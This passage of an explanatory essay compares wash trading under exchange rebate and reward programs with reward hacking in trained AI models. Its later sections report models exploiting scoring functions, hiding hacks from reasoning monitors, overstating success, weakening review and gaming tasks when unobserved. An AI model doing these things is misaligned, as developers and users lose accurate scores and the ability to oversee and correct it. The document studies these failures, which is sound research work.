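A detector can at best establish what happened, but a wash trade also requires intent. A self-trade doesn't establish intent, as Coinbase's two programs showed, so Victor and Weintraud's claim that self-trades leave no room for interpretation is true only of the result. If the law punished the result alone, any large firm with several independent strategies could break it by accident.

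Investigators have usually found evidence of intent outside the trading record, such as Mitsubishi's conversations with its broker, Lorenzen's orders to his traders and the City Power partners' messages. Gu revealed his intent in testimony, and his use of borrowed accounts and separate servers suggested he knew he had something to hide.

Software written to wash trade can provide similar evidence. Cong and colleagues describe the Ontario Securities Commission's case against Coinsquare, a Canadian crypto exchange. The commission alleged that the chief executive had directed staff to wash trade, that a founder had designed and written the code, and that the chief compliance officer had failed to take steps to stop it. In a July 2020 settlement, Coinsquare admitted to about 840,000 illicit wash trades, worth around 590,000 bitcoin in total. The US settlements with Gelber and Rosenthal Collins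 included no admission.

Blockchain records can sometimes show that a trading pattern is very unlikely to be accidental. The 1,811 wallets that traded with monasa's central wallet were all created within the same 18 minutes. In another market, 16 wallets passed the same 95 contracts along a chain of 985 trades in about a day. But a regulator also needs to know who planned the trades. When Sirolly and colleagues traced the money behind the ring of 1,028 wallets, the public trail ended at two crypto exchanges, Bybit and OKX. Only those exchanges could identify the customers who had sent it.

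## Changing the payment rule: which repairs work and what they cost

An exchange doesn't need to catch wash traders if its payment rule gives them nothing for wash trades. When CME stopped giving credits for trades within one firm, the self-trading at Rosenthal Collins stopped abruptly for a while. But a rule that reliably makes wash trading unprofitable also stops an exchange from paying people to trade in a market with too few traders, which is often the purpose of an incentive program.

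### Why anonymous trades can't carry a subsidy

Suppose an exchange pays a maker rebate of 30 cents per 100 shares and charges a taker fee of 25 cents, so it pays out a net 5 cents for every 100 shares traded. Two strangers who trade with each other split that subsidy, but one person trading between his own two accounts keeps all of it, ends with the position he started with, and can repeat the trade. An exchange that can't tell who owns the accounts must pay the subsidy in both cases or in neither.

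A self-trader also has costs that the exchange doesn't set, such as a broker's commission, the risk that an outsider takes one of his orders, and the chance of a penalty. If these come to *k* per trade, wash trading is profitable whenever *p* + *q* exceeds *k*. Outsiders are more likely to take his orders in a busy market, which raises *k*. The exchange can therefore offer a small subsidy in a busy market without making wash trading profitable, but almost none in a thin one.

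To pay out more than this safely, the exchange has to reward something that a second account doesn't help to produce. Volume doesn't qualify, and neither does open interest, because one person can use one account to bet that the price will rise and another to bet the same amount that it will fall. Trades between strangers would qualify, but an exchange that can't identify account owners can't tell which trades those are. A standing quote near the market price comes closest, because anybody may trade against it, and its owner loses money if someone takes it when it's outdated, however many accounts the owner has. This still requires outsiders to trade against the quote, so formulas that score quotes are weakest in empty markets.

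An exchange that knows who owns each account can keep the subsidy but withhold it from trades with the same owner on both sides. This works only as well as the exchange's ownership records, and it doesn't stop different owners from colluding.

Some caps work much better than others. If each account can earn at most $1,000, a person with ten accounts can earn $10,000. A cap on the whole program, such as a fixed pool, limits what the exchange can lose but not the share of the money that goes to farmers. A cap that holds the payment on each trade below the fees on that trade is much stronger, because extra accounts don't raise that limit.

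### Thresholds, tokens and benefits from elsewhere

Checking trades one at a time isn't enough when the reward depends on a total. In the earlier example of a volume threshold, each wash contract cost 50 cents, but 5,000 of them, costing $2,500 in total, earned a $10,000 bonus. The condition has to be that no set of extra trades raises the exchange's payments by more than the fees those trades bring in.

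A bonus that applies only to contracts above the threshold passes this test. At 10 cents a contract, 5,000 wash contracts can add at most $500 to the bonus, and they still cost $2,500. But this repair also weakens the incentive. A firm that trades 105,000 contracts now receives $500 instead of $10,500, so it has much less reason to bring its business to the exchange.

An exchange can also collect more than it pays out and still attract wash traders if somebody else pays their fees, as a wholesaler did for Gu. The condition therefore has to cover what the people behind the trade pay themselves, which the exchange may not know.

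When an exchange pays rewards in tokens, their value can change after the exchange has set the rate. If it pays a fixed number of tokens per dollar of fees and the token's price doubles, traders may receive $2 worth of tokens for each dollar of fees. To prevent this, the exchange has to set the reward in money, as FCoin did, and convert it to tokens at the current price.

Some benefits of wash trading come from outside the payment rule. Mitsubishi wanted a profit in a particular accounting period, and some Polymarket traders probably hoped for an airdrop. An exchange can make wash trading more expensive for these traders, but changing its fees won't remove their motive.

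### How dYdX changed its trading rewards

dYdX, a decentralized exchange for perpetual futures, tried several of these repairs. It originally divided a pool of its own tokens among traders every 28 days. According to the dYdX Foundation, which supports the exchange, the pool held 3,835,616 DYDX tokens, and each trader's share depended on this score:

*score = fᵅ × d¹⁻ᵅ*

Here *f* is the fees the trader paid, *d* is the trader's open interest, and *α* is a weight between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two, a trader who pays fees but never holds a position scores zero. If *α* is 0.7, doubling the fees without changing open interest raises the score by only 62%.

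The open-interest term rules out the simplest churning, but a wash trader can still hold opposite positions in two accounts. Putting up collateral for both ties up money, which makes farming more expensive, but the trader isn't exposed to price changes because the positions offset each other.

It also affected where the farmers' money went. A trader who wants the highest score for a given budget spends a share *α* of that budget on fees and the rest on holding positions. If competition drives total spending up to the value of the pool, as in the model used for PJM, total fees will be about *α* times that value. At $2 a token, the pool is worth about $7.7 million, and a weight of *α* = 0.67 implies about $5.1 million in fees. Raising the weight by 10% should raise fees by 10%.

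In *DRC* (a "request for comments" on dYdX's rules), Xenophon Labs predicted this relationship from its research on the exchange. Its proposal to increase the fee weight from 0.67 passed a vote. The match with the pool model suggests that many traders were paying fees to earn tokens, although it doesn't show that they traded with themselves. Xenophon Labs also found that rewarding open interest had no noticeable effect on the exchange's long-term growth.

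The dYdX Foundation's *Mid Epoch 12 Governance Review* records a July 2022 proposal by another participant, SLN Capital, to remove the open-interest term. If the reward pool were divided by fees alone, farmers would pay fees to the exchange instead of tying up collateral. They would still profit from self-trades as long as each dollar of fees earned them more than a dollar's worth of tokens, so the change would have recovered more of the subsidy without ending the farming.

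People also reviewed the trading. The dYdX Foundation (2022) excluded 14 addresses from its published data for 15 March to 12 April 2022 because it had identified them as wash trading. *Epoch 9* (2022) reports that the foundation identified none in the following period. The wash traders may have stopped or become harder to find.

In August 2022 the dYdX Foundation changed the formula partway through a 28-day period, and traders objected that this was unfair and that they had received too little notice. The foundation restored the old formula on 15 August, according to its *Mid Epoch 13 Governance Review*. Some traders had presumably already paid fees expecting a particular reward. Advance notice would have been fairer to them, but it also gives farmers time to exploit the old formula before it is replaced.

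For its new blockchain, dYdX (2023) abandoned the fixed pool. It limited the reward on each trade to 90% of the net fees on that trade, and total rewards to the net fees collected. A self-trader now receives at most 90 cents' worth of tokens for each $1 he pays in net fees, so farming of the old kind loses money unless the price used to calculate the reward is wrong.

Under the new rule, dYdX can give its customers a discount but can't pay them to trade, so the reward does little for a market that nobody wants to use. The discount also makes it cheaper to fake volume for reasons other than earning the reward. If each side of a trade pays 0.05%, a $1 million wash trade costs $1,000 in fees, and a 90% reward reduces that to $100. The safeguard isn't permanent, since dYdX token holders can vote to change the formula's parameters.

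### Paying for trade reports

US stock exchanges combine their trade reports and quotes into shared data feeds, sell access to them, and divide the income, which was about $394 million in 2004. *Equity Trading and the Allocation of Market Data Revenue* (Caglio and Mayhew, 2012) describes how the exchanges kept separate accounts for different groups of securities. Network A covered those listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and Network B covered those listed on the American Stock Exchange (AMEX) and smaller exchanges. Until April 2007, exchanges shared the income of both networks in proportion to the number of trades each had reported.

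In this reward pool, a trade of 100 shares counted as much as one of 20,000. An exchange received about $1.03 per Network B trade in 2004, compared with 15 cents per trade in Network A, which had over ten times as many trades. At $1.03 per trade, an exchange received $20.60 if someone split a 2,000-share order into 20 trades, but $1.03 if the order traded whole.

From 1997, several exchanges passed part of this income on to the firms that brought them trades. Boston paid out 50% and Nasdaq 40%. This gave brokers a reason to split their customers' orders, a practice called trade shredding or tape shredding. Other firms wrote programs that made large numbers of small trades for the rebates. Shredding inflates the number of trades, but it is not wash trading, because the shares change hands.

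Wash trades were profitable too. In its marketing materials, Nasdaq promised a "negative cost environment", in which the rebate on a Network B trade could exceed Nasdaq's fees, according to a report of investigation by the SEC (2005).

Irfan Amanat, chief technology officer of the electronic trading venue MarketXT, collected Nasdaq's rebate with a program he had written. The SEC's *In the Matter of Irfan Mohammed Amanat* (2006) explains the terms. A firm qualified if it averaged 500 trades a day over a quarter. Each Network B trade brought in $4.02 at the time, and Nasdaq rebated 40% of that, or about $1.61. Amanat asked a Nasdaq official whether trades between two parties within one firm would count, and learned that they would. On 22 March 2002, with a week left in the quarter, MarketXT was 18,000 trades short of qualifying.

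Amanat's program sent paired orders to buy and sell 100 shares of an exchange-traded fund, at first every six seconds. On the third day he shortened the interval to between one and three seconds, and the program made more than 11,000 trades. He was out of the office for several hours while it ran. Over the three days he made more than 14,000 wash trades and matched orders, and MarketXT received nearly $50,000. As in the earlier cases, a person had found the exploit and the program only repeated it. Amanat denied designing the program to wash trade. An administrative law judge dismissed the charges, but the commission reversed the dismissal, found that he had committed fraud, and barred him from the industry with the right to reapply after five years.

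Human review is a weak safeguard when the reviewers' division benefits from the trades. On the third day, a Nasdaq analyst checking an unrelated error noticed a single broker on both sides of the trades. MarketXT replied that they came from unrelated day traders. A Nasdaq supervisor found this implausible and suspected the rebates, but nobody referred the matter to the separate regulatory unit, whose automated surveillance had missed the trades. The SEC suggested in its report that poor training and Nasdaq's wish for a larger share of Network B trades may have contributed. Nasdaq and its parent neither admitted nor denied the report's statements.

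### The formula of 2005

The exchanges and the brokers' regulator first tried a prohibition. Between August 2005 and May 2006, they barred brokers from splitting customer orders except to get a better execution. The rules did not apply to firms trading for themselves. When NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange with a rebate program, adopted its rule, its average Network B trade rose from 319 shares to 598. Caglio and Mayhew found no significant increase when they weighted every security equally, so the splitting had probably been concentrated in a few heavily traded securities.

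The SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005) replaced the formula itself, with effect from April 2007. The new formula first divides a network's income among its securities in proportion to the square root of their dollar volume. A stock with 100 times the trading of another gets only ten times the income, which leaves more for exchanges that trade the stocks of smaller companies. It then divides each security's income among the exchanges as follows:

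| Share of income | What the exchange must contribute |
|---|---|
| 25% | Dollar volume of trades |
| 25% | Number of trades, with any trade below $5,000 counting as a fraction |
| 50% | Quotes at the best national price, measured by dollar size and time |

Under the old formula, an order for 2,000 shares at $25 each counted as 20 trades if a broker cut it into 100-share pieces. Each piece is worth $2,500, so it now counts as half a trade, and the 20 pieces count as ten. Because the count is halved and only a quarter of the income now depends on it, the SEC calculated that the incentive to shred had fallen by 87.5%.

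The formula did less to prevent wash trading. Someone who trades with himself can make each trade $5,000 as easily as $2,500, and larger trades also raise his exchange's share of dollar volume. The main protection against wash trading is that trades now earn half the income instead of all of it.

Several exchanges and trading venues feared that people would game the quotes instead, by flashing them too briefly for anyone to trade against, posting them in stocks that hardly trade, or hiding behind other people's orders at the same price. The SEC responded by counting only automated quotes that stay up for at least a full second. It also capped each security's income at $4 per qualifying trade. A security with ten such trades in a year and an initial allocation of $300 would receive $40, and the other $260 would go to the rest of the network.

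But the SEC relied chiefly on the risk of losing money. For the 2,000 least active Nasdaq stocks, it estimated that all the bids in a stock would together earn about a twentieth of a cent per second. A trader who lost one cent a share on a 100-share quote would lose $1, as much as all those bids earn in 33 minutes. The payment is for taking a risk, which a second account doesn't help a trader do, although this protection is weaker in stocks that outsiders rarely trade.

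The change had little effect on shredding at first. In the three months afterward, the average Network B trade on NYSE Arca grew gradually, by only about 5%, from 463 shares to 487. The SEC had changed what the exchanges earned, but Caglio and Mayhew suggest the effect was small because the exchanges did not immediately change their own rebate programs and still paid traders by the number of trades.

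It remains unclear whether paying for quotes improved prices or led to the gaming that people feared. The UTP Plan's *UTP Revenue Disclosure Q2 2026* (2026) shows that exchanges still use the formula.

### What the payments bought

The old formula also produced a natural experiment. On 30 November 2005, 40 exchange-traded funds moved their listings from AMEX to the New York Stock Exchange, which took them from Network B to Network A. At 2004 rates, the move cut the income from each of their trades by about 85%. A year earlier, QQQ, a fund that accounted for about 46% of Network B's trades, had left the network, which stood to raise the income from each remaining trade by over 80%.

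These changes in average daily trading are calculated from Caglio and Mayhew's figures, which cover a month on either side of the first move and three months on either side of QQQ's:

| Securities and exchanges | Income per trade | Number of trades | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 funds, seven exchanges | Fell | −87% | −8% |
| Securities left in Network B, five exchanges that had introduced rebates | Rose | +76% | +18% |
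| The same securities on AMEX, which paid no rebate | Rose | +19% | +15% |

When the income per trade fell, the number of trades suddenly dropped by 87%, but the number of shares traded fell only slightly. When the income per trade rose, the number of trades grew far more on the exchanges with rebates than on AMEX, while the number of shares traded grew by similar amounts. This suggests that the rebates had mostly paid for extra trade reports. The funds' new listing and the December holidays may have affected the first comparison, but neither is likely to explain such a large and sudden drop.

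A maker rebate pays for waiting orders, so it could in principle buy something more useful. But if takers' fees fund it, much of the benefit may cancel out. Suppose an exchange raises its taker fee and maker rebate by 10 cents per 100 shares. Competing makers can improve their prices by a tenth of a cent a share, but the customer pays exactly that much more in fees, so the displayed spread narrows while her total cost stays the same. In practice the adjustment is less exact because most share prices move in whole cents, and in Han's simulation a small rebate could fail to narrow spreads at all. A rebate funded by the exchange could lower the customer's total cost, but a self-trader could also collect that net subsidy.

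### US rules on rebates and tiers

The SEC limits rebates on stock exchanges indirectly, by capping the taker fees that fund them. In 2024 it voted to cut the cap from 30 cents per 100 shares to 10 cents for most stocks. *Reg NMS resized*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, lists among the SEC's concerns that brokers might send customers' orders wherever the rebate was highest. A lower cap would also reduce what traders can make by collecting rebates while someone else pays the taker fee, as Gu did with options.

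The lower cap is not yet in force. A federal appeals court rejected a challenge to it in October 2025, but the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) postponed it to November 2027 because firms had too many other changes to make. The SEC has also proposed rescinding the rule that generally stops exchanges from trading at worse prices than those displayed elsewhere, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026).

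Volume tiers remain legal, but since February 2026 traders must be able to work out every fee and rebate at the time of the trade. FindKnowDo's *SEC Extends Regulation NMS Compliance Deadlines* gives the date. *Cboe EDGX Exchange Amends Fee Schedule* reports that one exchange complied by basing its tiers on the previous month's volume.

This delays the reward for reaching a threshold but doesn't remove it. In the first section's example, a firm lost $50 on wash trades to raise its rebate by 2 cents per 100 shares. If the higher rebate applies to the following month and the firm trades 10 million shares then, it still gains $2,000. But it has to guess how much it will trade that month, which makes the wash trades somewhat less attractive.

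The most specific guidance for futures and event contracts is CFTC Letter 26-23, a staff advisory of 12 August 2026. Staff ask exchanges to match each incentive with the behaviour it may encourage. Chmiel reports that, for a threshold bonus, this means looking closely at trades that cluster near the threshold. Staff also recommend real-time alerts, though exchanges may show that another method works. An exchange that wants to close a loophole by changing a program's terms must file them again and wait through a new ten-business-day review.

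The letter also warns against guaranteed profits, unlimited rebates and payments larger than a program reasonably needs, according to Larsen and colleagues. This is close to the argument against net subsidies, but it leaves exchanges to judge how much is too much. It also complicates standing-quote programs, because staff are wary of stipends that cover a market maker's losses, and these stipends are largely meant to compensate makers for likely losses. An exchange could reasonably distinguish a fee fixed in advance from a promise to cover whatever the maker loses, because with a fixed fee the maker still bears the loss on each additional bad trade.

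## How these cases compare with reward hacking in reinforcement learning

When CME stopped paying for trades within one firm, it changed the payment formula but not the traders. Developers who train AI systems by reward also write a formula and find out later what it encourages. But their formula helps shape the system that optimizes it, which accounts for most of the differences between the trading cases and reward hacking.

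### How training produces a reward hack

In reinforcement learning, a program follows a policy, which sets the probability of each action in each situation. After the program acts and receives a numerical reward, a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. This cycle repeats, often many thousands of times.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, based on the judgement of people who watched it through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The viewers' approval was the proxy for a successful grasp. This behaviour required no plan to deceive the viewers, because any movement that happened to look like a grasp would earn approval and become more common.

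Some researchers treat reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the reward process itself, as a separate problem. dYdX is a rough parallel. It paid traders in tokens that carried votes on the reward formula, so a trader who successfully farmed rewards could gain some influence over the formula.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. For any policy *π*, let *J₁(π)* be its expected total reward under the true reward function, which measures what the designer wants, and let *J₂(π)* be its expected total under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies *π* and *π′* for which

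*J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)*

The proxy then favours *π* even though *π′* is better.

Suppose an exchange pays 10 cents for every contract a firm trades, charges no fees, and wants outsiders to be able to trade. The firm can follow either of these policies:

| Policy | Contracts traded | Payment | Contracts traded with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote prices to customers | 2,000 | $200 | 2,000 |
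| Trade between its own two accounts | 20,000 | $2,000 | 0 |

Self-trading ranks first by payment but last by the exchange's purpose, so the proxy is hackable. If the exchange refuses to pay for trades within one firm, self-trading earns nothing and trading with other firms earns $200, so the two rankings agree.

This repair is safe only relative to the policies in the table. At CME, Elsasser in effect added another policy by disguising his self-trades as orders for different packages.

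One might hope to find a proxy that no policy could defeat. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set includes every policy, even random mixtures, there isn't one, apart from two uninteresting exceptions. The proxy can rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, or it can pay the same for everything. The reason is easiest to see with three policies that a payment rule ranks correctly:

| Policy | Value to customers per day | Payment per day |
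|---|---|---|
| Quote tight prices every day | $1,000 | $100 |
| Quote wide prices every day | $400 | $60 |
| Stay away | $0 | $0 |

If the firm now tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to quote tight prices or stay away, customers get $500 of value on average and the firm earns $50. Wide quotes earn it $60 but give customers only $400, so the firm earns more from the policy that is worse for customers. The exchange could fix this by paying $40 for wide quotes, exactly in proportion to their value. But a rule that ranks policies correctly for every such mixture has to pay in proportion to value, so the exchange would need to measure value, which it had adopted a proxy to avoid.

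By this definition almost every incentive program is hackable, including good ones. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable only if the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

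For an exchange, a natural reference is how people traded before the program began. Wide quotes would then not count as reward hacking, because customers are better off with them than with no quotes. The PJM round trips would count, because they took money and transmission capacity from other members and supplied nothing in return. When two accounts pass a contract back and forth in an empty market, customers are no worse off than before, so the rule counts as hackable only if the exchange includes its own wasted money in the true reward.

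### Goodhart's law and unmeasured work

Researchers often explain failures like these with Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once the authorities rely on them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, only one of which involves an opponent.

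In the regressional form, a proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. An exchange that picked its best market makers by one month's volume would include some that merely had a busy month. In the extremal form, a relationship that holds at ordinary levels fails at unusual ones. Volume and liquidity normally rise together, but during the Flash Crash high-frequency traders rapidly traded contracts among themselves while liquidity vanished. The causal form arises when the proxy is a result of the goal and someone tries to raise the proxy directly. A deep order book attracts customers and so raises volume, but paying for volume needn't deepen the book.

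The adversarial form requires another party with its own goal, who learns the rule and arranges to score well on it. Gu, Lorenzen and Chen all fit this form. The boat that circled through green blocks fits the extremal form better. Hitting blocks is correlated with progress in ordinary racing, but training led the boat to an extreme where it wasn't.

A proxy can fail even without reinforcement learning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a 2018 study of programs that learned to identify pneumonia from chest scans. The programs partly learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. No one was trying to cheat, so a fine could not have deterred the error.

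Economists and management scholars studied the human version of reward hacking long before AI researchers took up the problem. In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), Steven Kerr collected examples of organisations that pay for the wrong thing, such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward research. He blamed this partly on a fascination with objective measures and partly on hypocrisy, meaning that the organisation is getting what it really wants and only says otherwise. Hypocrisy may also apply to crypto exchanges, which rank higher when reward farmers inflate their volume.

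Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) analysed what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose a trading firm's programmers have ten days a month to divide between raising its trading volume and improving its quotes in volatile markets. The exchange can measure only volume. If it pays for volume, each day spent on the quotes costs the firm money, so the programmers spend all ten days on volume. A fixed fee removes that incentive, and the firm loses nothing by dividing the time as the exchange would like. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can therefore be the best contract, even when incentives would work well for the measured task.

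Their argument depends on people doing some work without extra pay, as many salaried employees do. A trading firm with nothing to gain from a thin market will leave it, so an exchange can't simply flatten its incentives. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, since a system learns nothing from a reward that never varies. But developers can first train a system to imitate people, so that it behaves usefully before it receives any reward, and then optimize the reward only lightly. Skalse and colleagues suggest both imitation and limits on optimization as ways to avoid hacking.

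### Evidence from recent models

The AI evaluator METR runs models on programming and research tasks that a program scores. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 tried to raise its score by exploiting the scoring process or other loopholes in 0.7% of runs on a large set of general tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher on a set of AI research tasks, and on one of these o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on the research tasks because the model could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

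METR then added different instructions to one of the research tasks and ran each version 20 times. It counted how often the model's first response described a plan to reward hack. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Instruction added | Runs with a plan to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
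| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per version, chance alone could produce differences of this size, so the results don't show that asking for intended methods made the problem worse. But the instructions clearly did not solve it. When METR showed o3 one of its own reward-hacking plans ten times and asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered no every time.

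METR had also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores. It knew of only one case in which a person had cheated the way the models did. It also saw rare cases of simpler cheating, such as starting the clock late.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. The training put pressure on the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before it answers. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solutions with the characteristics of reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused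 the drop.

Suppose the run began with 100 hacks and the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who monitored only the words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

Krakovna and colleagues expected stronger optimizers to find loopholes that weaker ones miss. Rogero's survey of later work supports the idea that more capable models find more sophisticated hacks, but it reports mixed results on whether they hack more often. The coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. More capable models also generally hacked more on a test called ImpossibleBench, except for Anthropic's Claude models, but they hacked less on another test, SpecBench.

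### Traders and trained models compared

| | Traders on an exchange | Models trained by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Where the goal comes from | Mostly existed before the program | Training on the reward forms much of it |
| Who bears the loss | Other traders, token buyers, brokers, the exchange | Developers and users, sometimes outsiders |
| Speed of search | From a day to several months | Many automated attempts, and increasingly a reading of the rule |
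| What a repair teaches | That one trade no longer pays | Nothing without further training, then whatever still scores well |
| What others can observe | Orders, and sometimes messages and testimony | Every action, written reasoning and repeated runs |
| What deters | Costs, fines, bans and conscience | Penalties during training, and in some models the expectation of a check |

Traders wanted money before any exchange offered them a rebate, whereas a model's tendencies come largely from its training, and some experiments have observed these tendencies changing. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that increasingly favoured hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions as reinforcement learning on its capabilities continued. Rogero reports a similar result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They gave o3 different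 beliefs about what the user and the grading program preferred, and found that as training progressed, it increasingly followed what it believed the grader preferred.

The text a model is trained on can influence its behaviour, as reward can. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents about reward hacking, which changed how often the models hacked rewards. Most of the change came within the first 64 training steps, or about 59 million tokens. People also learn exploits from one another. City Power picked one up when Tsingas noticed a competitor's trades, but he already had a reason to copy them.

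The loss from a market exploit usually falls on identifiable people, such as the PJM members whose refunds shrank. When the boat failed to finish its race, the researchers lost only some computing time. This difference has narrowed as companies have deployed models. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions in which agents overstated their success or weakened the process for reviewing their work. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were apparently trying to cheat on assigned tests attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. The designer can also benefit from reward hacking for a while, because inflated test scores make a model look better, much as sham volume makes an exchange look better.

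It is hard to say whether people or learning systems find exploits faster. Chen took about eight months to find the round trip, whereas Gu began testing his idea within a day. Older learning systems needed many attempts, but each took few resources and could turn up something no person would have tried. Recent language models can make many attempts and also read the rule, as Gu did. A trader's discovery reaches others through public records or gossip, while IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that exploitative skills carry over to new tasks and can be taught to other models.

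Traders who know that a payment has ended have a reason to stop, as they did at Rosenthal Collins, but a trained model may continue the same behaviour after the reward is gone. METR points out that o3 receives no reward for its score on an evaluation, and believes it hacks there because similar behaviour earned reward in training. Correcting the scoring function therefore won't change a trained model until someone retrains it.

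METR warns that penalizing a model during training whenever a monitor detects hacking may teach it to hack in ways the monitor misses. It suggests using the monitor to find the flaw and then correcting the scoring function, which is roughly what CME did when it excluded trades within a firm. That isn't a complete solution. According to Rogero, OpenAI patched weaknesses that its models had been exploiting in an internal system and continued training the models. They found another way to use the same system within days, whereas the next exploit at Rosenthal Collins took a few months.

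Developers can observe far more than regulators can. They can record every action, change one part of the reward and run the training again, whereas regulators can't rerun the 2010 PJM market with a different refund formula. Developers can also read a model's reasoning, which is useful as evidence somewhat as the City Power partners' messages were. In a pilot with METR, OpenAI ran an automatic classifier over 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3 and gave METR the reasoning from the 15 that looked most suspicious. METR's staff confirmed that this reasoning discussed reward hacking. Google's result shows how training can spoil this evidence. Similarly, traders who expect investigators to read their messages have a reason to write less down.

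It also shows why a second measure is useful. Google could tell that hacking had not declined because it checked the solutions as well as the words. Sirolly and colleagues had no such check on Polymarket, so the fall in their estimate of wash trading was hard to interpret.

A trader weighs the rebate against costs the exchange doesn't control, so its size matters a great deal. In reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. A cost affects a learner only if the designer included it in the reward, or if earlier training made the system less likely to act in a certain way. A fine on the developer won't directly restrain the current model, though it may improve the next one.

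Some recent models respond to the prospect of being checked. *why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability, and on whether partial success earns points. This looks like ordinary deterrence, and it may likewise fail to prevent worse behaviour where nobody seems to be watching.

### The opportunism objection

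Gu wanted money and the exchange wanted waiting orders for its customers, so each accepted the rebate for its own reasons. Economists call it opportunism, or in Oliver Williamson's definition "self-interest seeking with guile", when one side of a bargain takes the payment and withholds what it was meant to buy. It may also be fraud if it involves deception. The boat, however, had no interests before training and made no bargain. The faulty reward produced the behaviour that then exploited it. One could reasonably say that the trading cases belong to contract law and police work, and that calling them reward hacking hides the feature that worries AI researchers most.

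The objection is right about where the goals came from, but it exaggerates the contrast. Rewards shape people's aims inside firms too. Rosenthal Collins gave its house trader a monthly rebate target, which presumably had a strong influence on what he wanted from the market on a given day. Chen, too, moved only gradually from betting on electricity prices to collecting the credit. And before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been shaped by a great deal of human writing, and probably by some training in how to behave.

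Recent models also resemble traders in that they can recognise what the other side wanted, whereas the boat had no conception of a race. When METR asked o3 about its plan, the model recognised that the user had wanted something else, much as Gu could explain in testimony that rebates exist to promote liquidity. If opportunism is defined by knowingly departing from what the other side expects, o3 comes closer to it than the early examples do. It is much less clear whether a model can act with guile in Williamson's sense, especially when it describes its hack openly.

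The main reply to the objection is that the proxy has the same flaw either way. Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking in terms of two reward functions, an environment and a set of policies, without reference to motives. If a payment rewards self-trading more than honest quoting, it does so whether the optimizer is a supplement seller with several brokerage accounts or a learning algorithm with no knowledge of exchanges. The loophole defence that Powhatan raised at PJM affects who should be punished, but not which behaviour the payment rewards more.

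The reply works well for questions about the rule itself. If a self-trade earns more than it costs, the rule can be exploited whoever the trader is, and capping the payment below the fee removes the profit for people and programs alike. Fixes that depend on recognising an owner or a product are also weak against both, since any optimizer that can present the same trade in another form can get round them. Developers could learn from these cases without assuming that traders and models have anything else in common.

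The comparison works less well for predicting which flaws an optimizer will find. A trader can see the delayed payoff of a volume bonus by reading the terms, but a simple trial-and-error learner would probably miss it. Conversely, Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that learned to exploit a bug in the simulator to hook its legs together and slide along the ground, which a person would be unlikely to think of. The same rule can therefore be safe against one optimizer and easily exploitable by another.

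An optimizer that can exploit a flaw won't always do so. Rarible used the same kind of reward formula as LooksRare but attracted little wash trading, and by Steele's account most traders who noticed the PJM round trip stayed away. METR's paid testers had money at stake and almost never cheated. Bad payment rules can survive for years partly because people hold back, whether from conscience, fear or lack of interest. A developer who trains a model on an equally bad rule can't assume the model will show the same restraint. On one of METR's tasks, o3 cheated in every run.
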